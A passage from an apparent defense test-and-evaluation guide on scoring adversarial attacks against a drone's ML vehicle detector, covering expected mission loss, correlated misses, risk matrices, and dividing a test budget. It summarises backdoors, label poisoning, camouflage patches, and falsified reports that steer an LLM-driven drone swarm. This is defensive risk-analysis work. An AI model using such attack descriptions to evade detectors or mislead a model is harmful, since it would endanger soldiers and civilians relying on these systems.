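| 4. Non to partially capable | 1 to 2.5 hours | Major loss of function | Controlled but unclassified, or new technology |
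| 3. Partially capable | 30 minutes to 1 hour | Partial loss of function | Controlled but unclassified |
| 2. Partially to fully capable | 5 to 30 minutes | Marginal impact | Public |
| 1. Fully mission capable | Less than 5 minutes | No impact | None |

The guide calls the table notional and lets each program choose its own columns. The delay column suits the guide's scenario, in which drones take turns watching a camp for 24 hours and could miss an important visitor during a long gap in coverage.

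Suppose an attack lowers the detector's recall from 0.90 to 0.70. (This and the other drone figures below are invented.) The flight finishes on time and no data leaks, so the attack scores 1 in two columns. The score in the middle column is ambiguous. The impact could seem marginal because the detector still finds most vehicles, or major because it misses three times as many as before.

Better wording in that column would help only a little, because each row describes a single outcome and a weaker detector produces a mixture. A compromise grade of 2 or 3 does not describe any single flight. The impact is 1 on most flights, because there is no launcher or the drone finds it. It is 5 on the few flights where the drone misses a launcher and soldiers drive into its range.

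The team therefore needs to know how often a model's errors cause a mission to fail. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) similarly counts a system-level attack on a self-driving car as successful only if the model's error affects other components and makes the whole system fail.

### Expected mission loss

Expected mission loss multiplies the chance of a loss by its size, so it can represent a mixture of outcomes. In Bryant's example, a system with a 10% chance of losing 50% of its mission capability has an expected mission loss of 5%. The 50% estimate can come from experts or from modeling and simulation.

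The same 5% also describes both a system that loses 5% of its capability on every mission and one that fails completely on one mission in twenty. Over 20 missions, each loses one mission's worth of capability on average. A commander can plan around the steady loss, for instance by flying a little longer each time. With the second system, there is a 36% chance that all 20 missions succeed and a 26% chance that two or more fail completely.

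Scorers also need to define "capability" before they can judge whether half of it is lost. For the drone, a reasonable definition is the share of launchers it finds by the end of a flight. The loss is then the drop in that share that an attack causes, divided by the share the drone finds without an attack.

### Three looks at the same vehicle

The drone may get several looks at a vehicle during a flight. If it gets three, needs to detect the vehicle only once, and has the same independent chance $p$ of detecting it on each look, then

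$$P(\text{found}) = 1 - (1-p)^3$$

With no attack, $p$ is 0.90 and the drone finds 99.9% of vehicles. If an attack lowers $p$ to 0.70, the drone still finds 97.3%, provided the misses are independent. But if the same camouflage defeats every look, the second and third looks add nothing and the drone finds only 70%.

| Case | Found per look | Found in three looks | Launchers missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
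| No attack, independent misses | 0.90 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Attack, independent misses | 0.70 | 0.973 | 27 |
| Attack hides some launchers from every look | 0.70 | 0.777 | 223 |
| Attack, all three looks always agree | 0.70 | 0.700 | 300 |

In the third case, the net completely hides two of every nine launchers, perhaps because of where their crews parked them, and has no effect on the other seven. Average recall is again 0.70, which is seven ninths of 0.90.

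A test on single images would give the same recall for all three attacks, but by the definition above, the capability lost is 2.6% in the second row and 30% in the last. The harm depends mostly on whether the model keeps missing the same vehicles, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

Civil aviation research shows how much the independence assumption can matter. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) calculates the chance that a warning system never detects that two aircraft are about to come too close, treating each exchange of surveillance messages as an independent trial. Looking ahead 7 seconds instead of 5 cuts that chance from 0.319% to 0.025%. A net that stays on a launcher all day removes most of the benefit of extra looks, because it obstructs each one in the same way.

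Misses can also be correlated when no enemy is interfering. *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking* (2025) found that the chance of detecting an object in video depends on how much of it is visible. A launcher half hidden by trees is hard to see on every pass, so the 0.999 in the first row is probably too high. The team should measure the three-look result both with and without the net, so that it doesn't blame the net for misses the trees caused.

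One way to measure the correlation is error consistency, which *Tracking objects that change in appearance with phase synchrony* (2024) uses to compare two observers. Here the observers are two looks at the same vehicle, with detection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. If $A$ is the share of vehicles on which the two looks agree, and $E$ is the share on which they would agree by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E} \qquad E = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

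Suppose that of 100 netted launchers, both looks find 63, both miss 23, and only one look finds the other 14. Then $A$ is 0.86, $E$ is 0.58 and $\kappa$ is 0.67. A $\kappa$ of 0 would mean that the looks err independently, and 1 that they always agree. These counts match the third row of the table.

The same problem arises within a single pass, where tracking software links detections across video frames. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small devices, keeps a recent high-confidence detection through at most two missed frames. Allowing five or eight lowered accuracy because outdated boxes stayed on the screen. Suppose two attacks each make the detector miss a launcher in ten of 30 frames. Such a tracker should usually keep the launcher if the misses fall on every third frame, but will lose it if they are consecutive. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) therefore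 counted an attack on a self-driving car's detector as valid only if it caused more consecutive misses than the tracker tolerated.

The effect of a painted pattern can last that long. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed camouflage on one car looked different from frame to frame as the viewing angle changed, and the resulting errors formed a consistent false motion. These errors carried through tracking and prediction and caused harmful decisions in the car carrying the camera. The drone team should therefore record the longest unbroken run of missed frames on each pass, along with the share of frames missed.

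### Errors that an average hides

Since a backdoor barely changes average accuracy, the team has to measure its consequence with the trigger present. If the detector misses every launcher marked with the trigger on every look, it is useless against those launchers, and the enemy chooses which ones to mark. Some evasion attacks are selective too. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), which attacks systems that recognize drones by their radio signals, defines success as a high rate of misses for one chosen type of drone and a low rate for all others.

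Even when an attack does change the average, the average can rank two attacks in the wrong order. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) added patches digitally to photographs of people. It compared the patches by average precision, a common accuracy score for detectors, and by the share of images in which at least one person was completely hidden from the detector. On one detector, one patch cut average precision to 3.2 and another only to 10.8, so the first looks more damaging. But the second hid someone in 80% of the images, and the first in 75%.

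Attacks can also cause false detections. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) sorted the effects of one attack on radar images into missed objects, false alarms, and objects detected with low confidence. A team that counts only misses would leave out part of the harm.

The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that plain accuracy can be a useless measure, since a model that always predicts no terrorist attack is almost perfectly accurate. The department recommends looking at both precision, the share of a detector's reports that are correct, and recall, the share of real targets it reports. Some popular scores weight the two equally, but the department notes that most commanders don't, so testers have to ask which matters more for the mission.

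A false-alarm attack can reduce the number of vehicles an analyst confirms without changing the detector's recall. Suppose the drone sees 1,000 objects, 20 of which are vehicles, and the detector reports 18 of the vehicles plus 1% of everything else, for a total of 28 reports. An analyst who spends three minutes on each can check them all in a two-hour shift. If decoys raise the false-alarm rate to 5%, there are 67 reports and the analyst has time for only 40. If the analyst checks reports in random order, those 40 include about 11 of the vehicles. Recall is still 0.90, but the share of vehicles confirmed has dropped from 90% to about 54%.

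A missile crew that fires on reports without checking them would waste more munitions. In this example, precision falls from 64% to 27%, so the crew would fire nearly three in four missiles at something that isn't a vehicle.

### Operators and civilians

The consequence also depends on how far the operators rely on the detector. The Department of War's example scenario assumes that they have "full trust in the system". This simplifies the exercise but leaves out one of the main reasons an attack can do more or less damage. Suppose an operator who watches the video carefully finds 60% of launchers without the detector. If an attack hides every launcher from the detector, that operator still finds 60%, while one who waits for the detector's reports finds none.

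Too little trust also does harm. If false alarms lead operators to switch the detector off, they lose its help on every flight, including those the enemy never attacked. They may leave it off even after the developer has fixed the problem, so the harm can continue after the attack has stopped working. The Department of Defense lists calibrated trust, or relying on a system as much as its performance justifies, among the areas where testing will be critical.

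A mission score can omit harm to civilians. Suppose an attack makes the detector report a bus as a launcher, and a crew destroys the bus on schedule. With no delay or data loss, an evaluator could easily decide that the system performed its function. The attack would then score a 1 on the notional table, although any death would be catastrophic under the military's safety standard. Programs can add a column for civilian harm, but they should keep it separate, because converting deaths into a share of mission capability would let a successful mission offset them.

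### Cyber risk to mission

In *Cyber Risk to Mission Analysis*, Alberts and McEver (2025) argue for assessing the consequence of a failure whatever its cause. They define cyber risk to mission as a function of how likely a computer-dependent capability is to fail and how that failure would affect the mission. A Pentagon office developed the concept, which covers cyber attacks, accidents and bombs.

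In two failures of systems that give pilots safety notices, having another source of notices made more difference to the military than whether an attacker was involved. In November 2022, a cyber attack corrupted data in a commercial tool, and the company took the tool offline. An airline that flies for the US military had no other trusted source, so it delayed and canceled flights. In January 2023, an accidental input error damaged data in the civil aviation authority's own system. The authority stopped departures and about 1,300 flights were canceled, but military airlift continued because the military had a separate system.

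This approach would save the drone team work. If wrong labels and a backdoor both make the detector miss one type of launcher every time, the team can score the consequence once and use that score for both attacks.

The cause still matters when it changes the pattern of errors, as with fog and a net. It also affects how soon the developer can repair the damage, since restoring an earlier model file fixes a tampered update but not a backdoor in the base model that every version shares. Alberts and McEver allow for this by counting only damage that nobody repairs in time. The team can do the same by attaching each consequence score to a short description of the failure and giving attacks with the same description the same score. The description covers which vehicles the detector misses, on how many looks, for how long, and whether anyone would notice.

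Alberts and McEver also plot mission outcomes against the share of critical computer assets lost, with one curve for the main plan and others for plans that need fewer of those assets. Where two curves cross, the commander should switch plans. Suppose scouts on foot would find 80% of launchers. If the attacked drone's misses are independent from one look to the next, it still finds 97.3%, and the commander should keep flying it. If the net hides some launchers from every look, the drone finds 77.7% and the scouts do better. Sending them limits the loss to about 20%, provided someone has noticed that the drone is missing launchers.

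Unlike Bryant, they don't accept probability times consequence as the measure of risk and call for operational judgment instead. A commander can then treat a rare total failure as worse than a frequent small loss, although another commander may judge the same case differently.

### Simulated missions

Musman, Temin and colleagues at MITRE called it "virtually impossible" to determine a cyber attack's effect on mission objectives with the methods then in use, and proposed modeling missions to do it. Recent simulations of drones and robots have begun to connect attacks on machine learning models with mission results, though mostly for civilian tasks.

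*Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) simulates drones that collect data from ground sensors on a schedule set by a language model. The attacker falsified the reports the model reads to make it send drones to the wrong sensors. Without defenses, the drones followed the attacker's exact schedule in 6.6% of time slots. Checks on the incoming reports cut this to 0.1%. But a combined measure of lost data packets and failed transmissions rose by 79% with one check and 74% with another, compared with no defense. When a check rejected a report, the system reused the last accepted one, so the drones worked from outdated information.

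A safety check on the finished schedule detected no attacks, but it reduced the attack's harm to the mission by 37.5%. A team that scored only the attacker's success would have preferred the checks on reports, even though they made the mission worse. The success measure also did not count slots in which the attacker diverted only some of the drones as successes.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025) studied robots that locate themselves by comparing camera images with stored ones. Their partly defense-funded study simulated attacks on image data from an office and a campus. Besides position error, they recorded the longest continuous time under attack and suggested treating the robot as lost if more than half of its route was under attack. That threshold was not based on observed cases of robots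 getting lost, so they also tried a range of others. An alarm that caught 75% of attacks and was wrong up to 25% of the time roughly halved the average position error, because the robot could change speed to avoid further attacks.

Losses can be easier to judge when they are expressed in equipment. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (2026) calculated how many drones a mission needs for a 99% chance of success, and checked the results with 1,000 simulated runs. Distorting the drones' map could raise the number needed under one of its two planning strategies. The drone team can similarly express its loss as the number of extra looks it needs. At 0.70 per look, with independent misses, six looks restore the original 99.9%, so the attack adds three looks, unless the net defeats every look, in which case no number is enough.

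A simulator is useful only if its errors resemble the real ones. The Department of Defense warns that a simulation may not reveal important failures if it doesn't run the system's actual software on the intended processor or if it omits some feature of the real environment. Correlation between misses is easy to omit. If the simulator draws each miss independently, it will always return 97.3% for the net, however poorly the real drone performs on repeated passes. The team should first measure $\kappa$ in flight and then check that the simulator reproduces it.

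Simulated missions should also include real crews. The team could give some crews the normal detector, some an attacked one, and some no detector, without telling the first two groups which they have. It would then record whether each commander treated the road as clear. The group with no detector is worth the expense because a badly degraded detector that operators trust may be worse than none.

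### Attack strength and sample size

A single test shows the consequence of an attack at only one strength, while testing at several strengths gives a curve. *SCORE* (2026) did this with simulated drones flying through fog, with visibility set from 40 meters down to 4. A flight counted as a success only if the drone came within a meter of its goal without touching a wall. The drone team could vary how much of the launcher the net covers, or what share of the labels is wrong, and plot the share of launchers found in three looks. If the curve drops suddenly between 2% and 5% wrong labels, the developer knows roughly how many bad labels an audit must be able to catch.

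Small drops in recall take many trials to detect. The table shows how many independent looks the team needs in each condition, with and without the attack, for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from a recall of 0.90 at the usual 5% significance level.

| Recall under attack | Looks needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 62 |
| 0.80 | 199 |
| 0.85 | 686 |

Published tests are often smaller. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested a printable hull patch meant to hide uncrewed boats from cameras. One detector missed 6 of 33 boat images (18%), and a larger one missed 8 of 35 (23%). The 95% intervals are about 9% to 34% and 12% to 39%, so the results don't show that either detector is better. According to the paper, single-digit differences are not meaningful.

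Correlation between looks increases the number of passes a test needs. If the drone takes ten looks at a launcher on each pass and $\kappa$ is 0.67, those ten looks provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Reaching the equivalent of 62 independent looks then takes about 44 passes over launchers in different places. A team that ignored the correlation would stop after seven. The team should spend its six weeks of camouflage flights on more launcher positions and more days, because extra video of the same parked launcher adds very little information.

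## Combining the scores and dividing the test budget

The drone team now has ranges for how likely an attack is to succeed and a way to score what it would do to the mission. It still has to combine the two and divide 20 tester-weeks among the tests. Military programs usually combine them in a risk matrix, a grid that turns a likelihood grade and a consequence grade into a risk grade. The Department of War assumes a five-by-five matrix in its table top guide but lets programs use other methods.

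### Errors in the five-by-five matrix

The Department of Defense's *RIO Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2023), which covers risks, issues and opportunities in buying weapons, describes how to rate risks with a matrix. The analyst estimates the chance of an event and grades it from 1 ("not likely", more than 1% and up to 20%) to 5 ("near certainty", more than 80% and up to 99%). The analyst then grades the event's effects on cost, schedule and performance, each from 1 to 5, and keeps the highest grade. The cell where the likelihood and effect grades meet is green, yellow or red, for low, moderate or high risk.

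The bottom likelihood band is too wide to distinguish rare attacks, because a 2% chance and a 20% chance both score 1. Four independent attacks with a 15% chance of success would each score 1, but the chance that at least one of them works is 48%, which would score 3. The Department of Defense tells programs to consider such combined risks too, but programs can't read them off the grid.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, possibly less than 10%. It can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example based on an older edition of the military's safety standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both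 arguably happen often enough for the top frequency grade. The first leak rates as medium because an ounce is a negligible spill, while the second rates as high, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones tend to be rare. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, "high" starts above 0.5 on each, and every hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with frequency 0.10 and severity 0.65 rates as medium because it is low on one scale and high on the other, but its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales rates as low, but its risk is 0.14. In this example, every medium hazard is a smaller risk than every low one. Attacks could easily follow a similar pattern. A net is easy to hang but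 may hide only some vehicles, while a backdoor is hard to plant but could hide all of them.

Some teams multiply the two grades to get a finer score, but this can also rank attacks in the wrong order because the grades are only ranks. Suppose a team uses the Department of Defense's likelihood bands and grades mission loss in five equal bands. One attack has a 41% chance of success and would remove 41% of the mission, so its grades are 3 and 3 and its score is 9. Another has a 40% chance and would remove 80%, so its grades are 2 and 4 and its score is 8. The first attack ranks higher, although its expected loss is 0.17 of the mission and the second's is 0.32. According to *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), which covers IT security, scenarios with the same multiplied score can differ in risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

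Adding the grades can give very different risks the same score. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix that weights likelihood by 0.4 and consequence by 0.6. Wall's formula multiplies the weighted grades, but the scores printed in the matrix are their sums. An almost certain event that does negligible harm scores 2.6, the same as an unlikely event that does serious harm.

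### The case for keeping the matrix

Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, replies that the discussion a matrix prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. A matrix also helps keep a workshop on track. If an operator grades a missed launcher 5 and an engineer grades it 2, they should find out why, even if nobody uses the rating afterward. Talbot reads Cox's article as a call for caution rather than a condemnation, and Cox does recommend using matrices with careful explanations of the judgments behind them. But Cox also concluded that the categories in a matrix can't be the basis for allocating resources effectively, which a test team has to do.

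The errors may be less common in practice than in theory. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested the criticism on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, the condition that Cox had warned about. Risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of a thousand, but the higher category contained the higher risks. Vatanpour and colleagues produced a reversal only by generating extra cases from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions without determining them.

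Their frequency scale may have helped, because most of its grades covered chances ten times as high as the grade below. A weapons program that has to use a matrix could space its grades the same way, so that chances of 0.5%, 2% and 20% get different grades.

Another defense of grades is that nobody has the numbers for anything more exact. Wall would have experts help build a quantitative model instead of choosing grades. His example is earthquake damage, where a model can draw on geological records of how often earthquakes happen and how strong they are. There are no comparable records of attacks on military models, so the drone team has to guess whether it uses grades or numbers. If it writes the guess as a range, readers can see how uncertain the guess is, and a test can prove it wrong. Krisper recommends ranges in place of grades, and the Department of Defense allows programs that have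 figures for mission loss to use them instead of qualitative scores.

### Dividing 20 weeks among four attacks

The inputs below are invented and replace the values in the attack tree. Trained experts might give ranges like these. The expected losses are for the case where the enemy attempts the attack.

| Attack | Chance of success | Mission loss | Expected loss, low | Middle | High | Tester-weeks |
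|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Camouflage | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.140 | 6 |
| (b) Wrong labels | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.250 | 10 |
| (c) Base model | 0.02 to 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.126 | 0.240 | 8 |
| (d) Update | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.060 | 0.120 | 0.180 | 4 |

At the low ends of the ranges, camouflage and the update tie for first, followed by the labels and then the base model. At the high ends, the order is labels, base model, update, camouflage. Camouflage drops from first to last even though the evidence is the same.

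Multiplying grades would make the order look more certain than it is. At the middle values, the base-model attack has a 21% chance of success and the update attack 20%. These chances fall in different likelihood bands, so the attacks score 6 and 3, although their expected losses differ by only 5%.

The team doesn't need a reliable order, however. It only has to choose among its original three plans. Adding up the expected losses that each plan covers gives these totals:

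| Plan | Weeks | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage, labels, update | 20 | 0.145 | 0.358 | 0.570 |
| Camouflage, base model, update | 18 | 0.132 | 0.346 | 0.560 |
| Labels, base model | 18 | 0.037 | 0.264 | 0.490 |

The first plan has the largest total whether the team uses the low ends, the middle values or the high ends. A team that worked down the ranked list would often miss this plan. At the middle or high values, it would test the labels and then the base model. The two weeks left would be too short for either of the other tests, so the team would end up with the plan that has the smallest total.

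Ranking by expected loss per tester-week works better, but at the middle values it still leads to the second plan because it ranks the labels last. With four attacks, the team can avoid both mistakes by listing every set that fits the budget.

The first plan's lead over the second is small, and the table places all four attacks at the same end of their ranges. If each success rate is instead equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, independently of the others, the first plan is best about 53% of the time, the second 43% and the third 4%. Camouflage and the update are therefore in the best plan about 96% of the time, while the choice between the labels and the base model is close to even.

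A small difference in the enemy's intentions could also change that choice. At the middle values, the second plan becomes best if the enemy is 10% more likely to attempt the base-model attack than the label attack.

Wall argues that risk depends on how the decision maker feels about the possible outcomes, as well as on their probability and size. Suppose the commander thinks harm grows with the square of the loss, so that losing 60% of the mission is nine times as bad as losing 20%, instead of three times. The second plan then overtakes the first at the middle values.

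### When a test result would change a decision

These totals credit each test with the whole loss that the attack could cause. But testing a net doesn't make the detector better at seeing through it. A test only helps if its result changes a decision, such as whether to pay for a repair. The Department of Defense calculates the return on a repair by subtracting its cost from the expected loss. In its example, a 70% chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $7 million, so removing that risk for $1 million returns $6 million.

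The value of information measures this benefit, which is how much knowing a test result before making a decision improves that decision, on average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the enemy is certain to attempt the label attack, which works either 5% or 50% of the time. The team considers the two rates equally likely. The expected loss is then either 0.025 or 0.25, with an average of 0.1375. The developer could stop the attack by paying a second firm to relabel the launcher images, but that money would otherwise buy flying hours worth 0.10 of the mission.

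Without a test, the developer should relabel, since 0.10 is less than 0.1375. With a perfectly accurate test, the developer would relabel only if the attack turned out to be strong. The average cost would be

$$0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.025 = 0.0625$$

The test is therefore worth 0.10 − 0.0625 = 0.0375 of the mission, and the program should run it if ten tester-weeks are worth less than that. This is far below the 0.1375 that the totals give for the labels.

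If the test gives the right answer only 80% of the time, its value falls to 0.015. If it is right only two-thirds of the time, it is worth nothing, because relabeling would be at least as good a choice after either result. The team should therefore check that ten weeks is long enough to get an accurate answer before it commits to the test.

The value of the test also depends on how likely the enemy is to try the attack. If the chance of an attempt is only 30%, even the strong version of the attack has an expected loss of 0.075, which is less than the cost of relabeling. The developer would then leave the labels alone whatever the test found, so the test would not be worth running.

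When the enemy is certain to try the attack, a test of this kind can be worthwhile only if the cost of the repair lies between the low and high expected losses. That range is 0.06 to 0.14 for camouflage and 0.025 to 0.25 for the labels. A wide range makes the result more likely to matter, which is a reason to test the labels or the base model.

Suppose, however, that the program has already decided to replace its base model. Testing the current model is worth little, even though it has the second-highest expected loss at the middle values, because the program will remove it whatever the result. The test could still matter if drones will fly with the old model for months and a bad result would ground them. Otherwise, the team should save the eight weeks for testing the replacement. The label test then belongs in the plan because the base-model test would not change a decision, which is a stronger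 reason than a lead of 0.012 in the totals.

A known weakness is also a poor choice for testing. If an engineer finds that the drone runs any model file, signed or not, the update attack will succeed almost every time. Its expected loss rises to about 0.6, the highest on the list, but a four-week test would only confirm what the engineer found. The Department of Defense treats an event with a probability at or near 1 as an issue to correct rather than a risk. The developer should add a signature check, and the team should then spend its four weeks trying to get past it.

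In the Department of War's process, a table top exercise usually ends with one of four recommendations for each attack: test it, accept or hold the risk, mitigate it, or analyze it further. A team that sends every attack in a red cell of the risk matrix to the testers skips the other three options.

### Choosing without probabilities

The team can apply some decision rules without estimating how likely each case is. The simplest is dominance. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. For example, testing only camouflage and the labels takes 16 weeks, so the team can add the update test without losing anything.

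None of the three full plans dominates another. That could change if an early result showed that the base-model attack works no more than 20% of the time. Its expected loss would then be at most 0.12, which is the minimum combined expected loss from camouflage and the update. The first plan would then dominate the third, so the team could drop the third without further estimates.

Where no plan dominates, the team can choose the one with the smallest maximum regret. A plan's regret is how much less it achieves than the plan that turns out, in hindsight, to have been best. In the table below, the first column of regrets covers uncertainty about the success rates. The second assumes that the enemy will use only one of the four attacks, that nobody knows which, and that the weakness behind any attack the team tests gets repaired.

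| Plan | Largest regret, success rates uncertain | Largest regret, enemy uses one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage, labels, update | 0.215 | 0.24 |
| Camouflage, base model, update | 0.238 | 0.25 |
| Labels, base model | 0.308 | 0.18 |

In the first column, the first plan has the smallest maximum regret. Its worst case occurs when the labels are at their low end and the base model is at its high end, because the team has then tested the labels when it should have tested the base model. In the second column, the third plan does best because the largest expected loss it leaves untested is 0.18, for the update.

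The second result doesn't account for the team's knowledge that an army at war will probably hide its vehicles but may never tamper with a base model. Treating the two as equally serious possibilities makes sense against an enemy who can see the test plan and choose an attack it leaves out. The next section considers that case. Otherwise, even a rough range for the chance of an attempt is a reason to keep camouflage in the plan.

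### Attacks that nobody listed

These calculations leave out any attack that isn't on the list. The Department of War says that table top exercises aim for a representative set of attacks, not a complete one, and reports that early exercises revealed a threat nobody had considered, portable USB drives. New attacks can also turn up during testing. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes a red-team method from Sandia National Laboratories in which the team can repeat any phase if its analysis reveals further gaps, but a team that has committed all 20 weeks has no time to do so.

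If the drone team kept two weeks in reserve, the best plan for the remaining 18 weeks would be camouflage, base model and update. Its total at the middle values is 0.346, only about 3% below the 0.358 for the full 20 weeks. A ten-week reserve would leave time only for camouflage and the update, and the total would drop by 38%.

No formula can set the size of the reserve, because the team can't score attacks that nobody has thought of. Two weeks is reasonable here because of how the test lengths happen to add up. If the program is replacing its base model, the team will need to test the labels instead and shorten one of its tests to make room for the reserve.

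The team also needs rules for the reserve, or delays in the planned tests will use it up. They could give the time to testers who didn't write the threat model, with making the detector miss a launcher as their only instruction. If a planned test reveals a new weakness first, the testers should investigate that instead. If the reserve is still unused near the end, the team can use it for the outside check of the labels.

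Setting priorities too early can keep attacks off the list. In *Focus on high priority threats(?)*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack warns that people may give priority to whichever threats come to mind first, and stop searching once they find a few that seem serious or the repair budget looks full. Nobody then goes back to the threats they ignored. He would first use a structured method such as STRIDE to ask what can go wrong, and set priorities only when deciding what to do about it.

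He adds that a ranking can depend on whose harm is counted. Academic work on language models gave a lot of attention to model theft, which worries the companies that build the models but may matter less than a model helping someone plan a mass shooting. Similarly, a drone developer might rank the theft of its detector above the detector missing a launcher, but the soldiers on the road would not.

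The usual objection to trying to list every attack is that time is limited and the team may never start testing. The industrial case study by Tuma and colleagues gives some support to assessing risk while searching for attacks, but it doesn't show that this would uncover an unfamiliar one.

Limited time is a better reason to rank the tests than to cut short the search for attacks, because adding an attack to the list takes minutes, while testing one takes the drone team at least four weeks. The team could set aside two days to fill in every cell of its STRIDE table before ranking the results. It should record the attacks it decides not to test, with the reason for each, and review them whenever the developer changes a supplier or the drone receives a new model.

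## What changes when the attacker reacts to the tests

The drone team has compared its test plans as if nothing it did would change the enemy's preferences. Suppose the camouflage flights show that a printed net hides launchers, and the developer retrains the detector until it detects launchers under the net. An enemy who learns of this has less reason to hang nets and more reason to bribe a labeler. The team's estimates of how likely each attack is may have been right at first, but they became wrong once the developer acted on the results. Accidental hazards such as fog don't become rarer when the developer makes the detector handle them.

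### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

American risk analysts have argued about this problem since the Department of Homeland Security began scoring terrorist threats in the 2000s. The department's formula, threat times vulnerability times consequence, is the formula for expected mission loss with its terms renamed, so criticism of it also applies to the drone team.

*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) finds that the formula ignores correlations among its three terms, that the risks it produces can't simply be added together, and that its scores don't show how best to divide a defensive budget. Cox preferred two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defense and then chooses the defense that results in the least harm.

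The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's methods twice. Its first review covered a 2006 assessment of 28 disease agents that terrorists might use. Experts estimated the probabilities that terrorists would choose a given target, choose a given agent and acquire it, and the model multiplied these probabilities along each chain of events. Five members of the review committee summarized the objections in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They wrote that the method treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or reactor failures, and they recommended models that calculate which action would best serve the attacker instead of requiring its probability as an input.

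They also argued that the method would have dismissed the attacks of September 11, because multiplying several small probabilities makes the expected harm look insignificant. This is less convincing, since any one plot among thousands should get a small probability. The better objection is that the method's probabilities stay fixed when defenses change.

The second, broader review, the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to break a problem into parts, but judged multiplying them "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. It rated the department's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes near the state of the art. Analysts could in principle handle dependence between the terms with conditional probabilities, as the drone team did in its attack tree.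 Feedback is harder to handle because a choice that lowers one term can raise another.

### Rankings that defeat themselves

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example of a ranking that becomes wrong once the attacker sees it. Experts rank five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the list avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attacker uses the third, so the attacks that the experts called most likely now have no chance of happening. A different attacker might trust the experts and use whichever attack they rate most likely to succeed, so that any ranking, even a random one, would come true.

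Past data can mislead in the same way. In another invented example, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so a defender would strengthen defenses against A. But skilled attackers had carried out most of the A attacks, and unskilled attackers had carried out nearly all of the B attacks.

| Attackers | Success rate, type A | Success rate, type B |
|---|---|---|
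| Skilled | 50% | 91% |
| Unskilled | 5% | 10% |
| All together | 46% | 11% |

For either group, B works about twice as often as A, so defenses that push attackers from A to B would roughly double the attackers' success rate. The drone team has no such records, but the published success rates in some severity scores have the same weakness, because they mix attackers with different skills and access.

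Defenders of probabilistic analysis accepted that terrorists adapt. In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) called this adaptation a major challenge and discussed game theory as one way to deal with it. They still considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of risk. They also saw no fundamental difference between estimating the probability of an attack and estimating the probability of an equipment failure, since both estimates depend on what the analyst knows. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that the critics' methods would work beyond toy examples.

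Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. They also pointed out that one counterexample, however small, disproves a general claim. But a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula fails in practice, and neither side measured that.

They also discussed a system for forecasting international crises, which had targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. An evaluation found that a naive model could come close to both by relying mostly on events from the previous period. Such a model misses every new outbreak of conflict, which is when a drone program would most need a warning.

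### A game with two routes

A small game shows how much the enemy's reaction can matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy can attack the drone through camouflage or through the labels. If the team does nothing, camouflage costs the mission 10 units and wrong labels cost 6. The team has one unit of effort for testing and repair. Putting a share $x$ of it into camouflage removes that share of the camouflage loss, and the rest of the effort reduces the label loss in the same way:

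$$L_{\text{camouflage}} = 10(1-x) \qquad L_{\text{labels}} = 6x$$

The team first estimates that the enemy will use camouflage with a probability of 0.8 and the labels with a probability of 0.2. Its expected loss is

$$0.8 \times 10(1-x) + 0.2 \times 6x = 8 - 6.8x$$

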